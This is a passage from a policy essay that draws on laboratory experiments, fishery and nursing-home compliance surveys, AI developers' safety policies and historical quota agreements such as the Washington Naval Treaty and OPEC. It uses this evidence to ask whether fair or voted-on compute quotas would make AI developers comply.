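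The cooperation game fits that explanation. Under the fine, cooperating gave a higher expected payoff only if a player was at least 94% sure that the other player would cooperate too. A vote could make players somewhat more confident of that. But information alone doesn't explain the vote's effect, because telling participants that most of their group had wanted the fine didn't change their behaviour when the computer had ignored the vote. Some participants may also have been annoyed that their vote didn't count, in which case the experiment partly measures the harm from ignoring people rather than the benefit of consulting them. Later experiments haven't consistently found that a vote makes weak fines more effective.

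This suggests that a vote on compute quotas would most improve compliance among developers that would comply if they trusted the others to do so. It would probably have less effect on a developer that gains by cheating even when everyone else complies. It could also fail to secure compliance from developers that lose the vote. If Beta and Gamma outvoted Alpha and chose equal awards, Alpha would be in the same position as the participants who opposed the fine, and it would have the most compute to hide.

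In *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games*, Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2014) found that people contributed more under a rule that equalised earnings if they had chosen it than if the experimenters had imposed it. But when groups failed to agree on a rule, cooperation collapsed, and they did worse than groups that had to rely on voluntary contributions from the start. Even so, participants who could vote earned at least as much on average as those under any of the imposed rules.

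### Cheating in laboratory quota markets

The closest laboratory match to a compute cap is a market in which participants hold permits to produce, can produce more than their permits allow, and face random audits. The economists Stranlund and Dhanda predicted in 1999 that a firm's initial allocation of permits in a competitive market would not affect how much it cheats. By producing one unit without a permit, a firm saves the price of a permit. A firm that cares only about expected profit keeps adding violations as long as

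permit price > chance of an audit × fine for one more violation

Every firm faces the same price and the same fines, so each can be expected to cheat by the same amount. A generous allocation makes a firm richer, but it doesn't change what it saves by cheating on one more unit.

*A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2007) tested this with 176 students at the University of Massachusetts in 36 sessions of eight people. Each session lasted about two hours and had 12 rounds. Participants earned $13.67 on average, plus $7 for showing up. The instructions described permits to produce an invented good and didn't mention pollution, so that participants' views on the environment wouldn't affect the results.

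In one version, the chance of an audit was 70%. The fines for the third and fourth units over the limit were 10.29 and 11.72, so the expected fines were 7.2 and 8.2. The predicted permit price was between 8 and 8.2, so the expected fine was lower than the price of a permit for the third unit but not for the fourth. Everyone should therefore have exceeded their permits by three units.

In each session, half the participants (high-value producers) could earn more from production than the other half (low-value producers). To separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the allocation, Murphy and Stranlund divided 56 permits in two ways. Either everyone got seven, or high-value producers got 13 each and low-value producers got one each. The table shows the average number of units over the limit.

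| Enforcement | Predicted for everyone | High-value and low-value producers with 7 permits each | High-value producers with 13, low-value with 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Medium, with frequent audits | 1 | 1.2 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 1.3 |
| Medium, with larger fines | 1 | 1.4 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 1.5 |
| Weak | 2 or 3 | 3.6 and 1.4 | 1.8 and 2.8 |

The prediction was only partly right. Violations didn't depend on how much participants could earn from production, but they did depend on the initial allocation. Participants expected to sell permits committed about 0.7 fewer violations per round than those expected to buy them. When everyone got seven permits, the expected buyers were the high-value producers, and when low-value producers got only one permit each, they were the expected buyers.

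Buyers cheated more than sellers even when everyone got seven permits, so resentment over receiving too little does not seem to explain the difference. Murphy and Stranlund considered whether sellers overvalued permits they already owned, withheld permits to raise the price, or disliked risk, but found none of these explanations satisfactory. Under strong enforcement, the difference between buyers and sellers practically disappeared.

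The unequal allocation, which gave some producers 13 times as many permits as others, also hardly changed the total amount of cheating, though it did change who cheated. With medium enforcement and frequent audits, the two groups of producers averaged 0.95 violations under either allocation. With weak enforcement, they averaged 2.5 under the equal allocation and 2.3 under the unequal one.

The initial allocation also did not change which group responded most to enforcement. Stronger enforcement reduced violations by statistically similar amounts for buyers and sellers. A regulator trying to minimise total cheating in a quota market would therefore have little reason to focus on developers with small initial quotas.

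### When quotas can't be traded

Murphy and Stranlund also ran sessions in which 132 students had fixed quotas that they couldn't buy or sell. A producer who exceeds a fixed quota gains whatever the extra unit is worth to it, so producers with more valuable uses or tighter quotas should cheat more. As predicted, high-value producers committed about two more violations per round than low-value ones, and looser quotas reduced violations by about one.

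With medium enforcement and frequent audits, for instance, high-value producers exceeded a quota of three by 4.1 units and a quota of seven by 2.7. The predictions from self-interest alone were 5 and 3. Producers cheated more when their quotas were smaller, as we would expect if they thought small quotas were unfair, but the financial incentive was more than enough to explain the difference. They cheated somewhat less than predicted, which could be a small sign of m or just caution about fines.

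The same reasoning shows which developers would be most tempted to exceed a non-tradable compute quota. Under the value formula from the trading example, one more unit would be worth $7.5 million to Alpha, $5 million to Beta and nothing to Gamma if awards were equal. Under equal losses, it would be worth about $4.2 million to Alpha, $8.3 million to Beta and $10 million to Gamma. Under the proportional rule, it would be worth $6 million to each. This is a practical argument for proportional quotas even if nobody finds them fair, although a different value formula would change the numbers.

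None of the experiments above varied rivals' shares while keeping people's own quota and incentives the same, so they can't separate resentment from self-interest. Experimenters could do this with the division of 400, where Beta gets 150 under both equal awards and the Talmud rule. Alpha gets 150 and Gamma 100 under equal awards, compared with 200 and 50 under the Talmud rule. The experiment would test whether people in Beta's position cheat more under one rule than the other.

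### From students to AI developers

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. A student who gives up a dollar to keep an agreement might not give up a year's salary, and a developer could gain billions by breaking one. If m grows more slowly than the gain from cheating, fairness and voting will matter less for developers than for students.

Companies also decide differently from individuals. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals and found that groups generally behave more selfishly. But a company that cheats, unlike a student in an experiment, has to involve staff who might refuse or report it. Employees who think a quota is fair could make cheating harder even if their managers care only about profit.

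Participants in Reuben and Riedl's game also saw everyone's contributions for free after each round, so they knew whom to punish. Developers would have to rely on imperfect audits. The quota-market experiments are more realistic in this respect because audits were random and their results private, but a fixed chance of detection is much simpler than having an auditor try to classify thousands of jobs.

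None of the main experiments let participants leave partway through to escape the rules, so they can't show whether an unfair quota would make developers leave. The experiments were also short. Among supporters of the fine, the effect of voting lasted for all ten remaining rounds, but the whole session took little more than half an hour. A compute agreement would have to last through years of growth, new rivals and changes of management, and some of the people running the companies would never have voted on it.

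## Do regulated firms and AI developers comply more when rules seem fair?

Fishermen under a catch limit face much the same temptation as AI developers would under a compute cap, because each gains by exceeding their quota and inspectors can't watch everyone. Researchers in several countries have asked fishermen whether they break the rules and what they think of them. In the most detailed of these surveys, profit and the behaviour of other fishermen predict violations fairly well. Opinions about whether the rules are fair predict violations poorly, and having a say in the rules predicts them somewhat better.

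Most of the evidence on companies also comes from surveys, which can show that an attitude is correlated with compliance but rarely that it causes compliance. For AI developers, the evidence is limited to their published policies, public statements and a few costly decisions.

### Malaysian trawlers and a closed zone

Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain why fishermen comply. Kuperan and Sutinen (1998) report in *Blue Water Crime* that inspectors typically catch fewer than 1% of violations, yet 50% to 90% of fishermen normally obey the rules. In one American fishery, flagrant violators grossed about $15,000 per trip from illegal fishing and were typically fined $3,000 to $15,000 when caught. With a 1% chance of getting caught, even a $15,000 fine has an expected cost of only $150. Unless fishermen badly overestimate the risk, many must place a high value (m in the deterrence condition)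 on complying for other reasons.

Kuperan and Sutinen interviewed 318 trawler fishermen in Peninsular Malaysia, where the government had banned trawling within five miles of the coast. Like a quota, the ban limited access to valuable fish. About 75% of the fishermen admitted breaking it at least once in the past year.

Fishermen were more likely to enter the closed zone the more an hour's trawling was worth there compared with outside. They also violated the ban more if they believed many others did, and less if they scored higher on a test of moral reasoning. The perceived chance of detection and conviction had no significant effect on whether a fisherman broke the ban at all, but those who thought it was higher generally spent fewer days in the zone.

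The interviewers also asked fishermen for their opinions on 12 statements about the ban and its enforcement. Fishermen who said the ban was fair violated it no less than others did. Those who thought it benefited all fishermen were less likely to violate it, and those who thought the government had considered fishermen's views spent fewer days in the zone.

Fishermen who thought the government was right to restrict fishing areas violated the restrictions more. Kuperan and Sutinen suggest that a violator benefits when a ban keeps everyone else out. An AI developer could likewise support a compute cap in public while exceeding it, because the extra compute is worth most when rivals obey the cap. But Kuperan and Sutinen also suspect that the questions measured legitimacy badly, which could explain the result instead.

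### British skippers and their quotas

A British study offers a closer parallel to compute caps because it concerns fishing quotas. Hatcher, Thébaud and colleagues (1998), in *An investigation of factors affecting compliance with fisheries regulations*, interviewed 69 skippers from an unnamed region of England. One refused to discuss his record. Of the others, 18 said they had stayed within their quotas the previous year, 30 said they had exceeded them by 10% or less, and 20 by 25% or more.

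Hatcher, Jaffry and colleagues, in *Factors affecting compliance with fishery regulations*, compare the answers of the 18 compliers with those of the 50 violators:

| Skipper's view | Compliers | Violators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of getting caught is 10% or more | 67% | 44% |
| My quota restrictions are fair on the whole | 33% | 28% |
| My quota restrictions are very unfair | 28% | 42% |
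| The pattern of inspections is fair | 78% | 84% |
| I am at least a little involved in the quota system | 44% | 26% |
| Skippers should obey quotas even if they think them unfair | 56% | 24% |
| All or most of my peers usually comply | 89% | 38% |

Most skippers in both groups thought their quotas were unfair. Violators were more likely to call them very unfair, but with only 18 compliers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The groups differed most in what they believed about their peers.

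In the 1998 statistical model, skippers were less likely to exceed their quotas if they expected to get caught, felt involved in the system or thought people should obey even unfair quotas. They were more likely to exceed their quotas if they thought their peers did. The size of the expected fine had a weaker effect, and the perceived fairness of the quotas had no significant effect. The model used 14 explanatory variables for fewer than 70 skippers, so small changes in the data might alter these results. The results are also preliminary and come from the project that led to Hatcher, Jaffry and colleagues (2000), *Normative and Social Influences Affecting Compliance with Fishery Regulations*.

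Every vessel nominally had the same quota, which makes this a rough real-world case of equal quotas for unequal companies. Skippers with higher earnings were more likely to exceed their quotas. Hatcher and colleagues give two reasons: the same limit costs a large boat more, and a fine matters less to someone who earns more. Both reasons would also apply to Alpha under equal awards, even if its managers felt no resentment.

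The first British study didn't measure how much each skipper stood to gain by cheating. Hatcher and Gordon (2005), in *Further Investigations into the Factors Affecting Compliance with U.K. Fishing Quotas*, tried to measure this and collected more detail on enforcement. They still found that skippers' norms had some influence, but concluded that economic incentives mattered more. This suggests that the first study may have attributed some of the effect of profit to attitudes.

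### Other fisheries

Studies elsewhere agree that money and detection don't fully explain compliance, but they disagree about how much is left to explain. *Enforcement and compliance with fisheries regulations in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines*, which draws on interviews with 792 fishers, concludes that deterrence is only a partial explanation. *A New Approach to Identifying the Drivers of Regulation Compliance* (Thomas, Milfont and Gavin, 2016), based on an online survey of more than 300 recreational fishers, found that social norms had the greatest influence. Recreational fishers have much less money at stake than a trawler owner, so they are a poor guide to how companies behave.

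*Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries* found that fishers in Tanzania responded both to the risk of punishment and to whether they considered the rules legitimate. But a small group responded to neither, systematically breaking the rules and paying bribes to avoid punishment. If a compute cap covered only a handful of developers, one that behaved this way could do far more damage than one fisher among hundreds.

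In a small survey reported in the Scottish Government's *Fishers' Behaviour and Attitudes Towards Compliance and Enforcement*, only 26% of fishers called the regulations fair, but 79% said they complied to avoid enforcement action and 62% thought that complying was right. Some thought that foreign boats faced looser enforcement, and others suspected that single operators were using several boats to get around limits, much as Alpha could split into several firms. A developer might have a similar complaint if a cap left out foreign competitors, even if the quotas were fair among the developers it covered.

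### Nursing homes and their inspectors

Companies differ from skippers because the manager who forms an opinion of a regulator may not be the person who decides whether to comply. Australian research on nursing homes partly avoids this problem, because the homes were small and the researchers interviewed their chief executives. The researchers could also compare the executives' answers with the government's inspection records.

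For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed 410 chief executives of nursing homes. They found partial support for the idea that homes comply more when executives expect inspectors to detect breaches, but neither the likelihood nor the severity of punishment predicted compliance. The regulator had only a narrow range of penalties, so the punishment result is weak evidence of how an AI developer would respond to a fine of 3% of its turnover.

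Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested whether fair treatment improved compliance. In the study, 341 chief executives rated several aspects of the regulatory process, including its consistency, its impartiality and whether mistakes could be corrected. Support was mixed, as only one aspect, control, was associated with changes in compliance. In this field, control usually means that people can influence the process, for example by putting their side of the case.

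Three separate studies found a link between compliance and having some say: the Malaysian fishermen who thought the government had listened, the British skippers who felt involved, and these executives. In a laboratory experiment, people also cooperated more under a fine they had voted for. Giving developers a say takes no compute from anyone, so it is worth offering even though the evidence is imperfect.

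Inspectors' behaviour may also matter. In other research on the Australian homes, compliance improved after visits from inspectors who criticised failings but aimed to bring managers back into good standing, and fell after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers. Homes whose inspectors were simply tolerant had results between these two.

Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that nursing homes improved more when inspectors trusted them. But inspectors intervened more in homes that were untrustworthy and likely to get worse. The inspectors' trust may have helped the homes, or the inspectors may have been good at predicting which ones would improve.

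Fair treatment may improve compliance only through personal contact. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) asked professionals how they would act in hypothetical business situations. Fair treatment and the legitimacy of the law mattered only when managers dealt with regulators directly. On this evidence, the conduct of embedded evaluators could matter more than that of an office that only receives a developer's compute reports, though it is unclear whether a developer's board would notice or care.

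*Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 studies of companies in general, 22 of them conducted only in the United States. Inspections were more effective than sanctions, which had mixed results. Knowing the rules, social norms and a considered belief in complying also seemed to have more effect than automatic reactions such as fear of punishment. The review wasn't systematic, and a Dutch financial regulator paid for most of it, but 13 of the 24 studies that looked only at compliance used official records rather than companies' own reports.

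### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known advocate of the view that fairness increases compliance. He argues that people who think an authority makes decisions fairly come to see it as legitimate, feel obliged to obey it, and so comply even when nobody is watching. CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide for public health researchers, divides procedural fairness into fair decision-making, where people have a voice and the authority is neutral, and fair personal treatment, where the authority is respectful and seems trustworthy.

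For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and fair procedures increased perceived legitimacy more than favourable outcomes did. Later surveys had similar results. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* cites one in which New Yorkers' views of police legitimacy influenced their behaviour more than the risk of getting caught did, but notes that there is little comparable research in conservation.

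Kuperan and Sutinen found nearly the reverse, with the effects of the ban mattering more than how the government made or enforced it. They suggest that people competing for a living may care more about results than about procedure. If so, AI companies would probably respond to rules more like the trawler owners than like the Chicago residents.

Surveys like these can find a link between perceived fairness and compliance even when neither affects the other, because tight quotas can make skippers more likely both to complain and to cheat. Suppose 50 skippers have tight quotas, which 80% call unfair and 80% exceed, and another 50 have loose quotas, which 20% call unfair and 20% exceed. Suppose also that within each group, skippers who call their quotas unfair exceed them exactly as often as the rest. Across all 100 skippers, 68% of those who call their quotas unfair would still exceed them,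 compared with 32% of the others.

Breaking a rule can also affect what people believe about it, because someone who cheats has a reason to decide that the rule was unfair or that everyone else cheats too. The Malaysian data probably include a case where behavior affected beliefs about detection. Fishermen in Terengganu spent an average of 102 days in the closed zone, compared with 8 to 21 in the other three areas, and also gave the highest estimate of the chance of detection, 45%. It seems unlikely that a higher expected risk led them to fish there more. They reported seeing enforcement officers far more often than fishermen elsewhere did, perhaps because they spent so much time where the officers were looking, and this may have raised their estimate. Kuperan and Sutinen also wonder whether some fishermen misunderstood the question.

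Self-reports may also be unreliable. The British skippers falsified records to hide their excess catch, and some of the 18 who claimed a clean record may have lied to the interviewers too. If resentful skippers admit cheating more freely than contented ones, resentment will appear to cause cheating even if it doesn't.

In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that research across the field hadn't shown that changing how officials treat people changes whether those people obey the law. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate and to report obeying the law, but argued that earlier experiences or the neighbourhood someone lives in could shape all of these. Tyler argued in the same journal that year that the research was strong enough to guide policy. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Glenn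 Walters and Colin Bolger confirmed that belief in legitimacy is correlated with compliance, but combining many correlations doesn't remove a bias they share.

Field trials can address the criticism better, but their results are mixed. In Queensland, drivers had a better opinion of the police after officers followed a short, respectful script at roadside breath tests. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers' trust in the police fell. Both trials relied on drivers' questionnaire answers.

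The strongest trial measured crime in 120 high-crime places in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) worked with police to randomly divide the places into two groups, one of which was policed by officers with intensive training in procedural fairness. Recorded crime there fell by 14% relative to the other group, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents reported less harassment and unnecessary force, but they weren't significantly more likely to consider the police fair or legitimate. So the training seems to have worked, though perhaps not in the way Tyler's theory predicts.

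That is better evidence than Nagin and Telep had in 2017, but it still concerns people on the street, who can't hire lawyers, lobby for a different rule or gain billions by breaking one. For companies, the evidence that fair procedures improve compliance is mainly correlational.

### What AI developers have promised, and on what conditions

Two of the leading AI developers have written their rivals' behaviour into their own safety policies. OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Rodriguez's paraphrase of the clause, "If someone else cuts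 corners, we might have to as well," leaves out these conditions.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

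Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of the policy dropped the company's commitment to pause alone if it couldn't make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In a later exchange reproduced by the blogger Zvi, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change and Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

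There are at least three possible reasons for making restraint depend on rivals:

- **Competitive loss.** A developer that holds back alone loses customers, investors and researchers to those that don't.
- **Unfairness.** Its managers may object to bearing a cost that others avoid, even if they could afford it.
- **Futility.** Its restraint protects the public less if a rival releases something equally dangerous.

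The policies' wording gives some clues about which reason applies. OpenAI's trigger is a rival's conduct, which fits all three reasons. Its condition about overall risk fits futility best, since a company acting out of resentment wouldn't need to check whether the public would be worse off. Anthropic's reported condition depends on the size of its lead. If fairness were the main concern, the condition would depend on whether rivals were also holding back, and a narrow lead would be no excuse. So competitive position probably matters more here than fairness, although a company may have reasons it doesn't put in a policy.

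The fisheries studies are ambiguous in the same way. British skippers who thought their peers were cheating cheated more themselves, perhaps because they felt like fools for obeying. But Kuperan and Sutinen point out that when many boats break a rule, the boats that obey it lose fish to the others, which could also explain the cheating.

### Holding back alone

Some developers have also accepted competitive disadvantages for the sake of safety without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. He thinks the delay probably gave up much of a lead of several months. He also says that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse are strict enough that competitors advertise their looser ones. OpenAI paused its biggest training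 run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

These cases suggest that m is above zero for both companies, but they don't show how large it is. Amodei was defending his company when he listed its sacrifices, and Zvi thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. Both companies also chose the measure themselves and could end it whenever they liked, neither of which a quota would allow.

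OpenAI's later decision on Astra was less cautious. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and it released the model anyway. The testers had no power to stop the release, so OpenAI accepted a risk but didn't breach a testing duty. The case shows that a developer might not wait after an inconclusive test unless a rule requires it.

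Pausing will probably set developers back further in the future than it does now. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause now sets a developer back about a month against its rivals. If a rival's AI systems could do all the work of AI research, the same pause might set the developer back several months. A developer that keeps a commitment today could therefore break it later, even if its managers think the rules are just as fair as before.

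In AI, there is also a wide gap between a manager's attitude and a company's decisions. Amodei has publicly backed limits on the speed of development, but Calvin complains that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of compute and is spending heavily on speeding up its own AI research. Amodei replied that these are ordinary business and began before his call for pacing. He may well be sincere, and Anthropic may want rules that bind everyone because it won't slow down much alone. But asking him in a survey whether he supports limits would reveal little about how much compute his company plans to use.

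A developer would be more willing to comply if an auditor could show that its rivals were complying too, whether it worries about losing ground to them, being treated unfairly or complying to no effect. Regulators can therefore justify verified compute disclosure without knowing which concern matters most. The two companies' policies are much less useful for choosing between proportional and equal quotas, because neither company's conditions cover how large its share should be.

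## What happened when rival states accepted quotas?

Governments have agreed several times to unequal limits on things they wanted more of. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 divided battleship tonnage among five navies. OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, has given its members production quotas since 1982. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This evidence is historical, so it shows more reliably what states did than why.

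| | Washington Naval Treaty | OPEC | Montreal Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Existing fleets | Reserves, capacity and past output, all open to argument | Past production and consumption |
| Rule | Fixed ratio of tonnage | Negotiated quotas, recently percentage cuts from a baseline | Equal percentage cuts, with later deadlines for developing countries |
| Verification | Notices of new ships, naval intelligence | Members' reports, outside estimates | Annual national reports, air measurements |
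| Penalty | Rivals could build more | Saudi Arabia could raise output and lower the price | Assistance first, then warnings or loss of treaty rights |
| Cheating | Overweight ships, French overbuilding near the end | Total output almost always above quota | Smuggling, missed deadlines, some secret production |
| Complaints of unfairness | Japan and France wanted larger shares | Growing producers wanted higher baselines | Developing countries had done little of the damage |
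| Exit | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Angola and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), among others | None |

### Battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were allies planning expensive fleets against one another. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building, scrap many ships and fix their fleets roughly in proportion to existing strength. This was a proportional rule based on past investment. The treaty set these limits, in tons:

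| Party | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of American tonnage instead of 60%. They assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% larger than the defender's to win. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, but at 60% it would be 67% larger. The planners therefore believed that the disputed 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed, determined whether Japan could defend itself.

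Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% anyway. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) argues that civilian and naval leaders were willing to give up ships for recognition as a great power. They also needed to save money, and Kato knew that Japan couldn't keep up with American shipbuilding. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases across much of the western Pacific. So a party may accept a small quota if it gets something else it values.

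The procedure was less fair than Japan knew, because American codebreakers were reading its delegates' telegrams and Hughes could find out the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The Japanese public learned of this in 1931, when the former head of the codebreaking office published a memoir.

Negotiators disagreed about what each country needed, so they couldn't set quotas for cruisers, which are smaller warships. Britain wanted 450,000 tons because of its empire, and offered the United States 300,000 and Japan 250,000. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit a country's total. Navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. A compute cap could likewise push developers to compete on whatever it didn't limit.

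### How well did the navies comply?

The powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of large ships and mostly stayed within their total tonnage limits until the mid-1930s, though the treaty provided for no inspectors. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so hiding one was nearly impossible.

A ship's weight was easier to misstate. Italy reported that its ships complied, but it built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons and later battleships of more than 40,000 tons, when the battleship limit was 35,000. Other countries used loopholes. Japan designed an aircraft carrier of under 10,000 tons because the treaty didn't count carriers that small. Britain put water in the hulls of two battleships to protect them from torpedoes and classed it as reserve boiler water, which didn't count as weight.

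France exceeded its allowance for new battleships in 1935 and 1936. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had just made a separate deal letting Germany rearm at sea. France's motive could have been resentment at a double standard or fear of the German navy, and it had good reason for both.

### Did Japan leave because its quota was unfair?

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, choosing to leave the treaty rather than violate it. Ambassador Saito's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, described "the discontinuance of the ratio system" as a basic aim of Japanese policy. A month earlier, according to the Press Association's *No Ratios*, Saito had called for a common upper limit for all navies. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, regretted the decision but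 accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

The political scientists Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee give reasons to take Japan's grievance seriously. Ward argues that when a rising power believes others will never treat it as an equal, hardliners gain influence at home. Mukherjee argues that rising powers are more likely to challenge an institution with closed membership and unfair procedures. Japan had grounds for both complaints. In 1919 other powers rejected its proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant, and in 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration.

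Oh's main objection is about timing. Japan stayed in the naval system for years after both insults, and joined further talks in 1927 and 1930. Its terms also improved at the 1930 London conference, which allowed it about 69% of American tonnage in smaller warships, and crowds in Tokyo cheered the returning negotiators. If the size of its share had been the main reason Japan left, it should have been more likely to leave in 1922 than in 1934.

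Japan's leadership and aims changed in the early 1930s. The depression of 1930–31 discredited the politicians who had defended both tight budgets and naval limits. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers and army cadets murdered the prime minister in 1932, and the navy minister forced out moderate admirals in 1933 and 1934. In 1934 a Japanese ambassador proposed that the United States recognise the western Pacific as Japan's sphere. Naval parity with Britain and the United States would have suited that aim, because both had to spread their fleets over several oceans.

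Japan's changed aims therefore seem to explain its exit better than the ratio does, though the grievance over the ratio helped by giving hardliners a cause that the public understood. The two motives are hard to separate in diplomats' statements, because "equality" described both what Japan thought it deserved and what it needed to dominate the region. President Roosevelt thought complaints about the immigration law were "a smoke screen". Oh's account is one interpretation among several, and it also gives status a large role in explaining why Japan complied for so long, so concern for status can keep a country in an agreement as well as lead it to leave.

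### Oil quotas and reserve claims

OPEC ministers set quotas by consensus, which effectively gives every member a veto. In the 1980s they had no settled formula, and members based their claims on their reserves, capacity, past output, population and need for money.

Declared reserves then rose sharply. In BP's annual statistics, Kuwait's rose from about 67 billion barrels in 1983 to 93 billion in 1984. The UAE's rose from 33 billion to 97 billion in 1986, and Saudi Arabia's from 170 billion to 255 billion in 1988. Iran, Iraq and Venezuela also declared large increases. Discoveries explain little of this, and several of the new figures barely changed for years even though the countries kept pumping oil.

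The timing makes quota bargaining a plausible motive but doesn't prove it. Western oil companies had run many of these fields before the governments took them over, and their estimates may have been too low. If the motive was a larger share, Kuwait's gain was short-lived. Its share of the six countries' declared reserves rose from about 16% to 21% after its increase, then fell below 14% once the others had raised theirs. The theory predicts this kind of competitive inflation when nobody checks the claims.

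### Why did OPEC members exceed their quotas?

Colgan (2014), *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared OPEC's quotas with US government estimates of production, because members have a reason to misreport their output. From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. Its nine principal members exceeded theirs by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day. The economist James Smith's earlier estimate of overproduction, for a different period, was only 4%.

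Quotas can affect output even when producers exceed them. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that ministers can set quotas low because they expect cheating. If they want 100 barrels and expect everyone to produce 10% over quota, they can allow 91.

Colgan therefore also tested whether output changed when quotas did. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the monthly variation in the nine members' output. Countries' production grew at almost the same rate before and after they joined OPEC. After Colgan controlled for oil wealth, investment risk and other factors, members did not pump their reserves significantly more slowly than other producers. Colgan writes that OPEC fails to meet its goals even though they are easy.

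Some economists disagree with Colgan about OPEC's influence. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, find that OPEC's market power shifted substantial production from cheap oilfields to expensive ones. That would require at least one producer to hold back cheap oil. Colgan's results don't rule out that Saudi Arabia did this on its own, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

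Weak enforcement explains the cheating better than unfairness does. Every member with a quota exceeded it in at least 72% of months, and Saudi Arabia, the group's leader, did so in 82%. The rich states of Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE exceeded their quotas more often than Venezuela and Iran did. If resentment were the main cause, cheating should have been concentrated among members with a particular grievance. However, these figures don't show how far members exceeded their quotas, and Colgan didn't measure what members thought of them.

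OPEC has no court and no power to fine. Its main sanction is for Saudi Arabia to pump more and let the price fall, which also hurts members that complied. Zawya's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* relays a Reuters report that Saudi Arabia and Russia raised output in 2025 partly to punish overproducers. (Russia belongs to OPEC+, the wider alliance formed in 2016.)

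### Baseline disputes up to 2026

The departures from OPEC+ are more consistent with complaints about quota shares. OPEC+ sets many of its quotas by subtracting a cut from each member's baseline, so a higher baseline means a higher quota. Angola announced in December 2023 that it was leaving, after a dispute over its target. The UAE, which had invested heavily in new capacity, left on 1 May 2026.

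*UAE's Opec exit was a policy decision, not a political one* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that UAE ministers discussed leaving OPEC in terms of flexibility and the country's "true production capability". The energy minister denied any division between the UAE and its partners, but *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) describes years of growing tension. *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the country's September output about 14% above what its quota would have been. The state oil company disputes that report. The UAE may have thought its quota unfair, but the prospect of selling more oil was enough reason to leave.

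OPEC+ has tried to settle baselines with an independent assessment. In November 2025 it approved a review of how much each member could sustainably produce, which the Saudi energy minister called the "most transparent" way to set production levels (Choukeir and Abdallah, 2025, *OPEC+ meeting's outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says*). The American consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton did the review.

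Iraq rejected the firm's estimate of its capacity, which was 4.9 million barrels a day according to Mint's *OPEC+ fails to agree on 2027 oil output plan*. Iraq claims 5.2 million. If every member had to produce 10% below its capacity, the higher figure would let Iraq produce another 270,000 barrels a day, worth about $5.9 billion a year at $60 a barrel. Iraq has threatened to leave if its quota doesn't rise, and Kazakhstan also disputes its figure.

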